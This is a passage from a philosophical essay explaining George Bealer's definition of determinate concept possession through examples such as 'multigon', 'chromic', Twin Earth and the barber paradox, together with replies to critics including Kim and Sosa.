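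Because the woman works alone, other people's usage cannot explain why her intuition matches the property, and neither can her surroundings. Still, *A Rationalist Account of Intuitions (Pt. 2)* asks whether the example shows what Bealer wants, and whether it helps that the woman introduces the word through use. It helps in one way, because if she had defined a multigon as a figure with five or more sides, she could answer the question by remembering her definition, and her answer would reveal little about understanding. But without a definition, nothing in her journal settles whether the word expresses the wide property or the narrow one, and Bealer does not say what does. A sceptic might suspect that her verdict about triangles *gives* the word its wide or narrow meaning, in which case her intuition could hardly fail to match the property.

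### A shade she has never seen

In a second example, a woman introduces the word "chromic" in her journal. She applies it to the shades she sees, such as red, blue and purple, but not to black or white. She has never seen gray. When she finally sees a central shade of gray, vivid and long-lasting, she wonders whether it is chromic. The word could express either the property of being a colour other than black and white or the property of being a colour other than black, white and gray. Again, Bealer held that her intuition would match whichever property the word expresses.

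The woman with the word "multigon" could have asked herself at any time whether it applied to triangles, but the woman with the word "chromic" could not have asked about gray because she had no concept of it. Bealer concluded that people can possess a concept determinately before they have the experiences or other concepts they need to decide what it applies to. He called determinate possession "Hegelian", after the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, because only later events can show whether someone has it now.

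Bealer used the case against Christopher Peacocke and James Higginbotham, who held, on his account, that anyone who understands a concept already knows implicitly every knowable necessary truth that involves it. The woman does not yet know whether some chromic shades are gray, but Bealer thought she understood what she meant by "chromic" all along. This is less obvious than it is for "multigon". The first woman already knew about sides and numbers, which are all she needed to distinguish pentagons from rectangles. It is harder to see what could have settled whether gray counted as chromic before the second woman had ever seen gray. Someone who doubts that her concept was definite at that stage could say that she completed it when she saw gray.

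Bealer concluded from the two cases that anyone who moves from a poor understanding of a concept to a full one can have more intuitions, because the "don't knows" disappear, and better ones, because the errors do. These intuitions need only be possible, in the widest sense, for the thinker or for an *epistemic counterpart* (a possible thinker whose whole epistemic situation is qualitatively the same). They can be possible in this sense even if the woman never thinks about triangles, or if the laws of nature prevent her or anyone else from seeing gray.

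He thought of determinate possession as the underlying basis of this possibility, much as the structure of a glass is the basis of its fragility even if nobody ever drops it. So in his view a person's intuitions come from their understanding, which is his answer to the suspicion that the woman's verdict gives the word its meaning. He added that readers who dislike underlying bases could take determinate possession to be the possibility itself.

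### The first version and its faults

The multigon case suggests a definition for one concept. A person possesses the concept of being a multigon determinately if and only if the person would have the intuition that a triangle can be a multigon if that is true, and would not have it if that is false. To cover every concept, Bealer replaced the question about triangles with a *property-identity*, a proposition that being F is the same property as being A. Here the test proposition is that being a multigon is the same property as being a closed plane figure with straight sides. The woman does not need an intuition about that whole proposition. Since there are only two candidate properties, her intuition about triangles implies an answer. The tests also include denials, such as the proposition that being a multigon is not the same property as having five or more sides.

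One difficulty remains before the definition can be written down. A person who badly misunderstands sides and figures does not understand "multigon" either, but nobody knows how much misunderstanding is too much. A definition that took concepts one at a time would have to say. Bealer therefore defined *determinateness*, which is a mode of understanding, meaning a way of understanding propositions. Misunderstanding and incomplete understanding are other modes. If the letter *m* stands for a mode and *p* for a property-identity or its denial, his first definition is:

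Determinateness = the mode *m* such that □ ∀*x* ∀*p* [ *x* understands *p* in mode *m* → ( *p* is true ↔ *x* would have intuitions that imply *p* ) ]

In words, determinate understanding is the mode such that, necessarily (□), whenever anyone understands a property-identity in that mode, the property-identity is true if and only if that person would have intuitions that imply it. If the woman became too confused about sides, she would no longer understand in that mode and the formula would not apply to her, so Bealer did not have to say how much confusion is too much. Only natural modes count, which helps to keep the definition from being circular. A person possesses a concept determinately if they determinately understand some proposition that contains it.

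Bealer himself found three faults in this version, all of which come from the word "would".

- The intuitions people would have depend on the questions they would put to themselves, and the definition does not say which questions those are. The woman has no intuition about triangles until she thinks of triangles.
- They also depend on how well people are thinking. If the question is hard and the thinker is tired or slow, what seems true may be false, or nothing may seem true at all.
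- What people would do depends on the laws of psychology, which could have been different. A definition of understanding should hold whatever those laws are.

### A priori stability

Bealer's solution was to ask where the following process could end. Someone who wants to settle a test proposition gathers intuitions about real and imaginary examples and about principles that look plausible. They look for the best theory of those intuitions, check its consequences against further intuitions, and start again. As they go, they try to get rid of the influence of received opinion, and they acquire new concepts that suggest new cases.

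The theory may give one answer today and the opposite answer next year. Its answer may then stay the same however long the person continues and whatever concepts they acquire, but a more intelligent or attentive person might still reach a different one. Bealer's example is the village barber who shaves all those who do not shave themselves, and nobody else. Such a barber may seem possible until we ask who shaves him. He would shave himself if and only if he did not, so he is impossible. A sufficiently intelligent person might see this at once.

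An answer has *a priori stability* when neither more concepts nor better thinking would change it. To write this in symbols, let *l* be a level of cognitive conditions and *c* a stock of concepts. Let V(*l*, *c*) mean that when *x* goes through the process at that level and with that stock, understanding *p* in mode *m* throughout, the resulting theory affirms *p*. Then:

*x* settles *p* with a priori stability ↔ ∃*l* ∃*c* [ V(*l*, *c*) ∧ □ ∀*l*′ ≥ *l* ∀*c*′ ⊇ *c* V(*l*′, *c*′) ]

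In words, there is some level and some stock at which *x* reaches the verdict that *p* is true, and necessarily, anyone in *x*'s place who went through the process at that level or higher, with that stock or a larger one, would reach the same verdict.

For example, let *p* be the proposition that being a multigon is the same property as being a closed plane figure with straight sides, and suppose *p* is true. The verdicts in this grid are invented. A blank means the woman's theory gives no answer.

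| Level of cognitive conditions | Small stock of concepts | Medium stock | Large stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | | |
| 2 | no | no | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | no | yes | yes |

With a medium stock of concepts, the woman's verdicts at the five levels are blank, no, yes, yes, yes. At level 1 she is too distracted to have any relevant intuitions. At level 2 she has some, but she has thought only about figures with many sides, and she theorizes that a multigon must have at least five. At level 3 she considers more cases and changes her mind. Every verdict from there on is "yes", both at higher levels and with the large stock, so if the pattern continues, the verdict is stable from level 3 with a medium stock. The "yes" at level 4 with the small stock doesn't start a stable region, because a "no" appears directly below it, where she is cleverer but still has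 too few concepts and builds the wrong theory.

One level counts as higher than another here only if it is at least as good in every relevant respect. The levels therefore need not form a single scale. If one person has a better memory and another is more attentive, neither is at a higher level.

A real grid would also have no last row, since the definition covers every possible level, however far above ours. So nobody could confirm that a verdict is stable just by watching it stay the same. A person who has answered "yes" at three levels in a row may have reached the stable region, or may change their mind at the fourth.

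With this notion, Bealer could define determinateness without the word "would". If ◇ means "it is possible that", and *x* includes *x*'s epistemic counterparts, the new version is:

Determinateness = the mode *m* such that □ ∀*x* ∀*p* [ *x* understands *p* in mode *m* → ( *p* is true ↔ ◇ *x* settles *p* with a priori stability ) ]

This removes all three faults. The definition no longer depends on which questions the woman happens to ask, because the process can include any of them. It doesn't depend on how well she is thinking, because it covers every level, or on the laws of psychology, because it concerns what is possible whatever those laws are. Bealer also called a priori stability a labour-saving device. Some approaches require us to know what knowledge is before we can say what it is to understand the concept of knowledge, but his only has to refer to the process by which somebody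 might eventually find out.

### Correctness and completeness

The double arrow in the definition combines two properties that a mode of understanding may have.

- *Correctness*: ◇ *x* settles *p* with a priori stability → *p* is true. If someone could stably settle a proposition while understanding it in this mode, the proposition is true.
- *Completeness*: *p* is true → ◇ *x* settles *p* with a priori stability. If a property-identity is true, someone who understands it in this mode could stably settle that it is.

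Correctness concerns the quality of the possible intuitions, and completeness concerns their quantity. Misunderstanding lacks correctness. Burge's patient could go on concluding that arthritis can occur in the thigh even if he became more intelligent and attentive, as long as he kept his misunderstanding. Incomplete understanding lacks completeness. A person whose concept of a contract has a gap about writing could think forever without settling whether a contract must be in writing, unless they first filled the gap and so came to understand the concept in a different mode.

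Completeness may also demand too much. Suppose that properties are the same whenever, necessarily, the same things have them, and that any description, however artificial, picks out a property. Then if God necessarily exists, being a tomato is the same property as being a tomato such that God exists. By completeness, anyone who determinately understood this identity could settle by pure thought that God exists. Bealer did not want a theory of understanding to imply that. He listed four ways out: reject one of the assumptions about properties, adopt a logic that separates artificial identities from genuine ones, define "artificial" in other terms, or take the notion as basic for now. He was sure that one of these must work, and most philosophers do need some such distinction elsewhere, but the definition is unfinished until somebody supplies the distinction.

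### Water and H₂O

Completeness also conflicts with *scientific essentialism*, the view that there are necessary truths which people can discover only by experience. Since the 1970s many philosophers, including Bealer, have accepted that one such truth is that being water is the same property as being H₂O. Completeness requires that anyone who fully understands this proposition could settle it by thinking alone. Nobody could, so either nobody fully understands the concept of water or completeness is too strong.

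Bealer thought it was too strong and weakened it by asking what people who understand the concept of water can work out without a laboratory. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical composition, abbreviated XYZ. Bealer held that anyone who understands the concept of water should have the intuition that, if all the water here is H₂O, the liquid on Twin Earth is not water. This requires no chemistry, because the intuition is about what follows if water is H₂O.

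A person with this intuition can also see that there could be people in the same epistemic situation as ours who drink a liquid with some fixed composition, and that a true proposition about that liquid could have the place in their thinking that "being water is being H₂O" has in ours. That proposition is a *counterpart* of ours. So although the person cannot settle whether the original proposition is true, they can settle that it has a counterpart that is. The weaker version of completeness is:

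*p* is true → ◇ *x* settles with a priori stability that some counterpart of *p* is true

Someone who thought of water as whatever quenches thirst would fail this test. They would count any thirst-quenching liquid as water, whatever it was made of, and so would deny that being water could be the same property as having a certain composition. They would have misunderstood what general kind of thing water is. Bealer called the part of a concept that specifies this its *categorial* content. The categorial content of the concept of water includes the fact that water is a stuff, but not that it contains hydrogen.

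To argue that categorial content is substantial, he compared water with drink. If every drink on Earth were made of certain hydrocarbons, and people on Twin Earth quenched their thirst with something made of different ones, most of us would still call the second liquid a drink, though we would not call XYZ water. A liquid is a drink because of its use, but it is water because of its composition.

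Even this is too simple. If the water on Earth had turned out to be of two chemical kinds, as jade is, a liquid on Twin Earth that consisted of only one of them would still be a kind of water. If all our water had consisted of tiny organisms, a lifeless liquid with the same chemicals would not be water. If all the samples on Earth looked and behaved alike but no two had the same microscopic structure, anything that looked and behaved the same way would be water. Bealer suggested that the categorial content of water is a set of conditionals that determine what would count as water, depending on what the samples around us turn out to be like. People who understand the word seem to know these conditionals without having been taught them.

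The weakened clause makes no difference for concepts that do not depend on the environment. Bealer called a proposition *semantically stable* if its counterpart in any population in the same epistemic situation must be the same proposition. On a planet that seemed just like ours to its inhabitants, the word "water" might mean something else, but the word "and" could not. If a property-identity is semantically stable, settling that it has a true counterpart also settles that it is true, so the original, stronger version of completeness still applies.

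*Intuition and the Autonomy of Philosophy* classes "water", "heat", "gold", "beech" and "elm" as unstable, and lists "necessarily", "true", "conscious", "believe", "know", "evidence", "good" and "ought" among the stable terms. Bealer conceded that "time", "space", "causation" and "matter" might have unstable uses, but thought philosophers could still ask their questions in more general terms, such as "a kind of space". If he is right, thought alone could in principle settle most of the central questions of philosophy. Anyone who thinks that the nature of knowledge or goodness depends on the environment, as the nature of water does, will reject this part of his argument even if they accept his definition.

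### Beeches and elms

The weaker completeness clause can be satisfied by people who know too little. Putnam could not tell a beech from an elm, but he knew that both were kinds of tree, and he had all the right intuitions about Twin Earth, such as that the trees called "elms" there would not be elms if they belonged to another species. Under the weaker clause, he would count as understanding both concepts fully, which he plainly did not.

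What Putnam lacked was knowledge, and no single piece of knowledge would have made the difference. He could have learned about the leaves, the bark, the seeds or the diseases, and countless combinations would have done equally well. Bealer doubted that anyone could list them. His solution uses what happens to people as they learn. Someone with a poor understanding of elms who goes on absorbing truths about them will eventually come to understand the concept fully, and so will leave their poor mode of understanding behind. Someone who already understands the concept fully can go on absorbing truths without changing modes. So he added this clause:

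*p* is true → ◇ *x* believes *p* while understanding *p* in mode *m* (for any *p* that *x* could believe)

Bealer must intend this clause to cover long lists of truths joined by "and", which are themselves truths, because his explanation of it concerns people who absorb "ever more" true beliefs. If the clause covered only one small truth at a time, it would look too easy to satisfy. Putnam could have learned that elms have lopsided leaves, or that a fungus killed millions of them, and still confused them with other trees. But he could not have believed a long list of truths about elms while still understanding elms as poorly as before. Bealer also considered requiring that the belief be rational, and testimony from a trusted informant could meet that requirement.

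Bealer included belief in a definition that had otherwise relied on intuition because no intuition could reveal whether a particular tree is a beech or an elm. In such cases, full understanding can consist only in a person's beliefs. Where intuitions are possible, they determine whether a person fully understands the concept. He kept the categorial clause too, since a person might learn truths by rote without their affecting what seems true.

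Determinateness, in the finished definition, is the mode of understanding that has three properties:

- *Correctness.* Whatever a person could stably settle while understanding it in this mode is true.
- *Categorial completeness.* For any true property-identity that a person understands in this mode, they could stably settle that some counterpart of it is true.
- *Noncategorial completeness.* A person could believe any truth that they understand in this mode, and are able to believe at all, without ceasing to understand it in this mode.

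In each case an epistemic counterpart may take the person's place. Bealer made one last adjustment because there might be several modes with all three properties. If there are, determinateness is the general kind to which they all belong. Some philosophers believe that we are directly acquainted with our own sensations, and understanding something through acquaintance might be one such mode.

### Kim's objection

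In 1998 the journal *Philosophical Issues* published Bealer's definition with comments by several philosophers. Jaegwon Kim found something attractive in the idea that how people respond to a concept's identities determines whether they possess it, but he objected that Bealer's definition is far too demanding. On Kim's reading, possessing a concept requires intuitions about its identity with every other concept, which nobody has. You can understand what a triangle is without ever having considered whether being a triangle is the same thing as being a prime number, or having heard of many of the other things you might compare it to. Another commentator, Orlando, raised the same point.

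Bealer (1998), in *Concept Possession*, answered that this was "a simple scope error", meaning a mistake about which part of the sentence a condition governs. With C for the concept and A for anything we might compare it with, the two readings are:

- Kim's: if *x* possesses C, then for every A, *x* has intuitions about whether being C is being A.
- Bealer's: for every A, *if* *x* already determinately understands the proposition that being C is being A, then it is possible for *x* or a counterpart to settle whether it, or some counterpart of it, is true.

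The woman with the word "chromic" shows the difference between Kim's reading and Bealer's. Before she sees gray, she has no intuitions about whether being chromic is being a colour other than black, white and gray. Kim's reading would imply that she did not possess the concept. On Bealer's reading, her lack of intuitions does not show whether she possesses it, because she does not yet understand the proposition. Once she does, she could settle whether it is true.

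Bealer traced the error to his critics' broader assumption that correctness and completeness are properties of one person's grasp of one concept. They are properties of a mode of understanding, so the definition begins with "necessarily, for all *x* and all *p*", and we have to consider everyone who could understand anything in that mode. Burge's patient, for instance, could presumably have reached stable and correct verdicts on many questions that had nothing to do with thighs. If correctness belonged to his grasp of each proposition separately, he would count as understanding those propositions fully. But his mode of understanding is misunderstanding, which leads him to a false verdict about thighs and would lead other people to false verdicts about other things. So his mode isn't determinateness, even where his verdicts are correct.

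Bealer was right that Kim had misread the formula. But the correction makes the definition more abstract, because it now applies to people only through the mode they are in, and we cannot tell which mode a person is in from their answers to a few questions.

The critics also raised an objection that does not rest on a misreading, which is that someone might determinately understand a property-identity and still never have an intuition that settled it. Bealer replied that a person's intuitions increase with intelligence, and that the definition places no limit on how intelligent the person or their counterpart may become. If they still had no such intuition, he argued, only a lack of understanding could explain it.

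### Mary and the experience of red

David Sosa (1998), who is not the Ernest Sosa who criticized modal reliabilism, made the opposite objection in *Getting clear on the concept*. As Bealer reports it, Sosa argued that someone could meet the definition without fully understanding a concept. His example was Mary, a scientist invented by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary knows everything that science can teach about colour vision, but she has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She knows what wavelengths people call red and what happens in their brains when they see it, but she does not know what seeing red is like.

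Mary understands the concept of experiencing red very well, except that she can't recognize the experience. Sosa suggested that understanding a concept determinately in every respect but this one might be a mode of understanding with all three of Bealer's properties. If so, the definition would count Mary as fully understanding the concept, though she obviously doesn't.

Bealer answered with a test proposition. Someone looking at a ripe tomato says that what it is like to experience red is the same property as being like *this*, where "this" refers to the quality of their experience. The proposition is true, but Mary cannot settle it as long as she understands it only in her limited way, so her mode of understanding lacks categorial completeness. If she wrongly thought that seeing red was like seeing blue, she would eventually reach false verdicts, and her mode would lack correctness.

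This works only if Mary can understand the test proposition in her limited mode. The definition covers only propositions people understand in the mode in question. Sosa could reply that nobody can understand "like *this*" without having had the experience, in which case Mary's inability to settle the proposition would not count against her mode. Bealer could say that she understands it secondhand, as Putnam understood "elm".

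He could also have chosen a test that doesn't rely on the word "this", such as the proposition that an experience of orange is partly like an experience of red and partly like one of yellow. Mary uses all of these words, and she may have read that the proposition is true. But however intelligent she became, thinking would not make it seem true to her while she had no idea what any of these colours looked like. People who have seen the colours can tell that it is true without reading anything.

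Sosa's second example was about basketball. Bealer thought that coaches know well what a fast break is, and may even know what it would be like to make one, though many are too uncoordinated to do it. They lack a skill, not a concept. This seems right, and it limits what the example of Mary can show, because not every ability connected with a concept is part of understanding it. The definition gives Bealer a principled way to tell which abilities are. If someone who lacks an ability can't settle some true property-identity by thought, then the ability is part of understanding. A coach's clumsiness doesn't prevent him from settling any such identity, so the skill isn't part of understanding what a fast break is.

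### Intuitions or beliefs

All three critics asked why the definition needs intuitions when it could refer only to beliefs. *A Rationalist Account of Intuitions (Pt. 2)* raises the same question, as well as whether people have intuitions, in Bealer's demanding sense, about ordinary concepts such as being a fireman or a tractor.

Bealer answered that a definition based on belief would have to borrow his devices, such as a priori stability, to avoid obvious counterexamples. If it then turned out to be correct, it would not refute his own, since a notion can have two correct definitions. He preferred his because, for many questions, people have no belief until an intuition leads them to one. Suppose a lecturer asks students who have never studied logic about the sentence "Necessarily, the number of planets is greater than seven". The sentence is false on one reading, because there could have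 been seven or fewer planets. It is true on another, because the number that is in fact the number of planets is necessarily greater than seven. Before the lecture, the students believe neither that the sentence has two readings nor that it doesn't. The good students come to believe that it has two only after they think about it and see both.

The example is convincing for questions that people have never considered. It is less clear that it extends to questions about firemen and tractors. A person's verdict on an odd case, such as whether a volunteer who has never attended a fire is a fireman, may be a quick judgment that does not seem necessarily true. Bealer could say that with enough thought such judgments would either become real intuitions or be dropped, since he expected intuitions to increasingly govern beliefs about a priori matters as a person's thinking improved.

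### What the definition promises

In the multigon case, the woman's first intuition about triangles is right because the question is elementary and she is thinking normally, but the finished definition guarantees only that a stable verdict is right. In the grid, the woman's theory at level 2 was wrong even though she understood the concept determinately throughout. An individual intuition can even stay wrong permanently, as our intuition of the naive truth principle may. In a later paper about mistakes over what is possible and necessary, Bealer argued that such intuitions keep their force as evidence despite being fallible, because careful a priori argument can in principle identify and remove the mistaken ones.

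By definition, a person who possesses a concept determinately has correct stable verdicts about it. This implies that a person whose stable verdicts about a concept were false would not possess it determinately, but it does not show that anyone's stable verdicts are true. To reach a conclusion about people, Bealer also needs his claim that some thinker could determinately possess the central concepts of philosophy. *A Rationalist Account of Intuitions (Pt. 2)* points out that defending the intuitions people have now would further require that they already possess those concepts determinately.

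Completeness concerns only property-identities, and philosophers also ask questions of other forms. Bealer thought that completeness applied to more questions than it seems to. One property-identity is that being a triangle with three equal sides is being a triangle with three equal angles. Another is that a function on numbers is Turing computable (a machine following fixed rules could calculate it) exactly if it meets the logicians' definition of "recursive". Proving such identities requires axioms of geometry or arithmetic, so anyone who could stably settle them would also have a theory that included the axioms, and could use it to answer many other questions. This reasoning is plausible for mathematics, where proofs have a known structure. The later paper *Bealer and the autonomy of philosophy* argues that it is not enough for philosophy, because even if Bealer is right about determinate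 possession, it does not follow that people could answer the central questions by reflecting on their intuitions.

A similar gap separates the definition from the modal reliabilism it is supposed to explain. According to modal reliabilism, there is a single level of cognitive conditions at which a thinker's theory would be right about most of their intuitions. According to the definition, each true property-identity that they understand determinately has some level from which the verdict on it, or on whether it has a true counterpart, is stable. These levels could differ for every proposition and rise without limit, so at any given level a thinker might have settled some questions while most of what seemed true to them would be settled only at a higher one. To close the gap, Bealer would have to show that a thinker at some attainable or at least possible level would already have stable verdicts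 on most of the questions their intuitions concern.

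## A tribe that falls asleep and the appeal to ideal conditions

Bealer's definition explains what an ordinary person understands by referring to the verdicts of possible thinkers who may be far better than any human being. He supports this approach, which can seem odd, with a series of examples about people who understand a sentence perfectly well but cannot answer a question about it.

### A logician and four tribes

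The series begins with a logician who keeps a private journal in the symbols of formal logic. One day he starts to write a new kind of sentence, with square brackets around the symbols for a property. His inferences show that when he brackets the symbols for being white, the sentence is true exactly when something is white. It could mean either that something is white or that the property of being white has an instance. Neither could be true without the other, but Bealer counts them as two propositions because the first generalizes about things and the second describes a property. The logician's use of the brackets does not settle which one he means.

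Bealer asks us to suppose that the logician has one of the two meanings in mind and understands it fully. If he is thinking normally and asks himself which it is, the right answer will seem true to him. Bealer deliberately chose a dry example, in which the two meanings are equally natural and useful and both belong to ways of thinking we already have. So the logician's success does not depend on one meaning being more obvious, on his surroundings or on other people's usage.

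Imagine a tribe whose only language is this notation. Its members understand their bracketed sentences, think as well as the logician does, and have the concepts they need to ask which of the two meanings the sentences have. The right answer will seem true to them too, so it did not matter that the logician worked alone.

A second tribe is just as intelligent but has no concept of a generalization or of a predication (ascribing a property to something), so its members cannot ask the question. Bealer held that their sentences still have only one of the two meanings, because the difference belongs to the elementary grammar of the language. If they later acquire the missing concepts and still understand their sentences as before, they will have the right intuition. This tribe shows that people can understand a sentence without being able to ask every question about it.

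The members of a third tribe cannot acquire the concepts, or cannot keep the question in mind if they do. They fall asleep whenever somebody tries to teach them. Drugs or brain surgery could improve their minds, and they would then answer as the others did. This tribe is the clearest reason for not using the word "would" in a definition of understanding. If we asked its members the question as they are now, they would fall asleep, even though they understood their sentences all along.

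The last tribe cannot be treated. By a law of nature in their world, anything that might enable them to consider the question, even a transfer into another body, puts them into a coma, and they die. The law covers every other being in that world too, so no cleverer being could consider the question for them. Bealer thought that their sentences could still have a definite meaning, which they understood. The right intuitions are still possible, but only in the widest sense of "possible". The members of the tribe, or of another whose epistemic situation is qualitatively the same, could have had better minds without any immediate change in how they understood their sentences. Bealer did not require the improved thinkers to be the same individuals, so he could set aside whether these very people could have had such different minds, which has nothing to do with what they understand.

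In this example we know that the better thinkers are possible, because we can consider the question ourselves. Bealer warned against making that a general requirement, because it would be "a preposterous form of anthropocentrism" to suppose that the best possible minds are human.

It is hardest to accept that the last tribe understands its sentences. The logician's use of the brackets did not settle what he meant, and nobody in that tribe's world could ever think or do anything that depended on the difference between the two meanings, so a sceptic may doubt that the sentences mean one thing rather than the other. Some philosophers would look for the answer in an inner code in which the brain processes sentences, but Bealer thought it was easy to construct counterexamples to that proposal. In Bealer's favour, the third and fourth tribes could be alike in everything they have ever said and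 thought, and differ only in what would happen during an operation that nobody performs. It is hard to believe that such a difference could determine whether they understand their own language. Anyone who accepts that the sleeping tribe understands its sentences therefore has good reason to accept that the last tribe does too.

### What makes one thinker better than another

Bealer lists the cognitive conditions as intelligence, attentiveness, memory, constancy "and so forth". He leaves the list open and does not define constancy, which presumably means judging steadily from one moment to the next. The conditions he names are usefully distinct from getting the right answer, since a person can have a superb memory and be wrong. The stock of concepts is not on the list because it varies independently of these conditions, as the second tribe shows.

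We can learn from experience how good the conditions are without making that experience part of the argument. Someone who notices they slept badly has a reason to distrust what seems true to them that morning, but their tiredness is not evidence about what knowledge is.

Bealer does not add up a thinker's strengths, because a higher level must be better in every relevant respect. The scores in this table are invented.

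| Thinker | Intelligence | Attentiveness | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Bruno | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Cora | 10 | 9 | 7 |

Cora is at a higher level than Ada and Bruno, and neither of them is at a higher level than the other. Ada's verdict can still be stable if Bruno disagrees with her, because stability depends only on what happens at higher levels.

If Ada and Bruno reached opposite verdicts that were both stable, then Cora, who has all the concepts that either of them has and understands the question as they do, would have to agree with both of them, which is impossible. So the incomplete ranking does not allow such verdicts as long as, for any two levels, there could be a thinker above both. Bealer did not argue for this condition, but nothing obvious prevents two good qualities from improving together.

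He also took no position on whether there could be an infinitely intelligent thinker. If there could, no computer program would be able to list everything in that thinker's best theory, but the theory would still have to be consistent, explanatory and economical.

### The barber

Bealer's example of a mistake that better thinking removes is the impression that his village barber is possible. To derive the contradiction, let S(*x*, *y*) mean that *x* shaves *y*, and let *b* be the barber. Since he shaves exactly those who do not shave themselves, for every person *x*:

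S(*b*, *x*) ↔ ¬ S(*x*, *x*)

The barber is a person too, so we can put *b* in place of *x*:

S(*b*, *b*) ↔ ¬ S(*b*, *b*)

So there could be no such barber.

Three people might respond to the description in different ways. To the first, the barber seems possible, perhaps because it is easy to picture a man going from door to door with a razor, and this person looks no further. The second has the same first impression, but then asks who shaves the barber, finds the contradiction and gives up the idea. The third thinks so quickly that the barber seems impossible at once. Better thinking therefore helps the second person correct a mistaken intuition by theory, and keeps the third from having that intuition at all.

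*The Origins of Modal Error* (Bealer 2004) attributed the mistake to a cognitive deficiency and distinguished it from that of Burge's patient, who misunderstands the concept of arthritis. This seems right. We could tell the same story about a library catalogue that lists all and only the catalogues that do not list themselves. Someone taken in by both stories does not misunderstand both shaving and catalogues. Perhaps they misunderstand "all" or "not", but the explanation of their mistake uses those same words, and they usually follow it easily.

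### How near actual thinkers come

In *Intuition and the Autonomy of Philosophy*, Bealer replies to the possible objection that ideal thinkers are no help to people who want to know whether to trust their own intuitions. He says that the concepts of intuition, evidence and understanding apply to us as well as to ideal thinkers, and that the closer we come to the ideal, the more of its benefits we have.

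Bealer described two ways of coming close to ideal conditions. One is to consider elementary questions, where there are fewer ways to go wrong. For the most elementary, he thought, the only remaining threat would be something like Descartes's evil demon, which could tamper with a person's thoughts. He did not decide whether such a demon is possible, but he argued that we should proceed as if there were none, because we will succeed if there is none and will have lost nothing by trying if there is one. The other way is to work together, criticizing each other's intuitions and building on what earlier generations wrote down. Bealer believed that a whole civilization working on philosophy over historical time could obtain authoritative answers to a wide variety of central philosophical questions.

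Bealer took people's wide agreement in their intuitions about simple, concrete cases as evidence that we are not hopelessly far from ideal conditions. This agreement is encouraging, but people can share a mistake, as the barber case shows. Bealer was pessimistic about intuitions of general principles. He listed philosophers from Parmenides and Spinoza to Berkeley and Hume who built their systems on a few principles that they found compelling and others rejected. He thought it would be hubris to suppose that our own general intuitions had become reliable, and he recommended deferring to intuitions about concrete cases. His reply therefore supports a verdict about the traveller and the disguised poodles better than it supports a general theory of knowledge.

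The reply also assumes that a thinker who comes closer to the ideal comes closer to the truth. The definition does not guarantee this, because it concerns only where a person's verdicts finally settle. The woman with the word "multigon" could be right at one level with a small stock of concepts, then become cleverer, build a more ambitious theory and be wrong. Bealer needs the further claim that, for elementary questions, verdicts become stable early, at levels that people actually reach. He suggested that this might be so for a proposition as simple as "red is red", but said he did not need to judge. It is plausible for De Morgan's law too. We have no idea how high the level would have to be for goodness or freedom.

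### Experiments and more modest conditions

Bealer accepted that no psychological experiment could test the necessary tie between intuition and truth, because the tie holds in conditions that people may never reach. He wrote that even if our whole civilization failed to find the truth, this would show only that our conditions were not good enough. He thought that a superior species might be able to test a civilization like ours, but that no civilization could test itself.

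Bealer expected experiments to show that individual intuitions, and perhaps whole theories built on them, can be mistaken. He disagreed with the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who had held that experiments could not demonstrate significant patterns of irrationality in human beings.

The fact that experiments cannot test a claim about concepts is no objection to it. Bealer compared his project with the work of logicians in the 1930s, who made precise what it is for a problem to be solvable by following rules, and that work was not empirical. The drawback is that the tie between intuitions and the truth gives us no reason to trust any particular human intuition unless we also know how good our conditions are. Experiments can help us find that out. If people's verdicts on a case depended on which other case they had just read, this would be evidence of poor constancy, and so a reason to distrust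 their verdicts.

The philosopher Antti Kauppinen proposed conditions that people can actually meet. When philosophers claim that "we would say" something about an imaginary case, he took them to be predicting how competent speakers would answer if they considered the case in adequate circumstances and were influenced only by semantic considerations, which concern what the words mean. The last condition matters because people often refuse to say something true if it would mislead. Many people will say no if asked whether a father of three has two children, though strictly he does. Bealer also lists such conversational effects among the sources of mistaken intuitions.

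Kauppinen's account does not require anyone to be more intelligent than people already are, so what ordinary speakers say matters directly. A questionnaire would still not be enough, because it does not show whether the respondents were competent or what influenced their answers. But his conditions would not prevent the barber mistake, since a competent speaker in a quiet room can easily think that such a barber is possible. Requiring enough intelligence to see the contradiction would bring the conditions closer to Bealer's ideal. Kauppinen's conditions are better suited to finding out how people ordinarily apply a concept than to settling a hard question about it.

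### Whether the concept stays the same

Bealer's process requires the thinker to understand the question in the same way throughout, because otherwise a person could reach a new verdict just by coming to mean something else. But it is often unclear how anyone could tell whether a new verdict comes from better thinking or from a new concept. Bealer supposes that the surgery improves the sleeping tribe's minds without changing how its members understand their sentences. Surgery could instead change what they mean by the brackets, and their answers afterwards would not show which had happened.

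The barber is an easy case because the person who made the mistake can follow the correction. Each step uses concepts they already had, and at the end they agree that they were wrong. This suggests a test: an improved thinker has kept the old concept if the original thinker could have reached the new verdict by steps they would accept one at a time.

Bealer relied on something similar in his account of *local misunderstanding*, a temporary lapse in someone who understands a concept fully. He compared it to a cold in an otherwise healthy person. One of his students had the intuition that −3 is a prime number, and was also sure that a prime is divisible only by itself and one. But −3 is also 3 × −1, so by that definition it isn't prime. Then the student noticed that 3 = −1 × −3, so if negative divisors counted, 3 would not be prime either. Since 3 plainly is prime, he concluded that the definition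 concerns only the natural numbers. Bealer took this as proof that the student had understood the concept all along, because he corrected the lapse using his own intuitions.

If the student had learned some algebra, he might instead have kept his first intuition and revised the rule about divisors. Modern algebraists call −3 a prime element of the integers, using a definition on which the negative of a prime is also prime. Both routes start with the same student, who acquires new ideas and accepts each step. Bealer could say that the algebraists have a different concept from the one the student started with, and most mathematicians would agree. But if we say this only because the second route leads to the wrong answer, we are using the answer to decide whether the concept stayed the same.

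Bealer's other example raises the same problem. He imagines that Putnam has the intuition that the liquid on Twin Earth is not water, and that Rudolf Carnap, an eminent philosopher of science, has the intuition that it is. It would be absurd to say that either man misunderstands the everyday concept of water. Bealer thinks that Carnap's theories have caused a local misunderstanding, and that he would recover by considering more cases. For instance, Carnap would probably deny that Twin Earth's "diamonds" were diamonds if they were made of cubic zirconia, a common imitation. A defender of Carnap could reply that he began with the concept of a liquid with certain observable features, and that the examples persuaded him to adopt another. Both accounts fit everything Carnap would say as he considered the cases.

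Bealer would reply to such doubts that there is a fact about whether someone's understanding has changed, and that his definition can refer to this fact without telling us how to discover it. This is a fair defence of the definition, but it does not help people who have changed their minds about knowledge or justice and want to know whether they are still thinking about the same thing.

### The autonomy of philosophy

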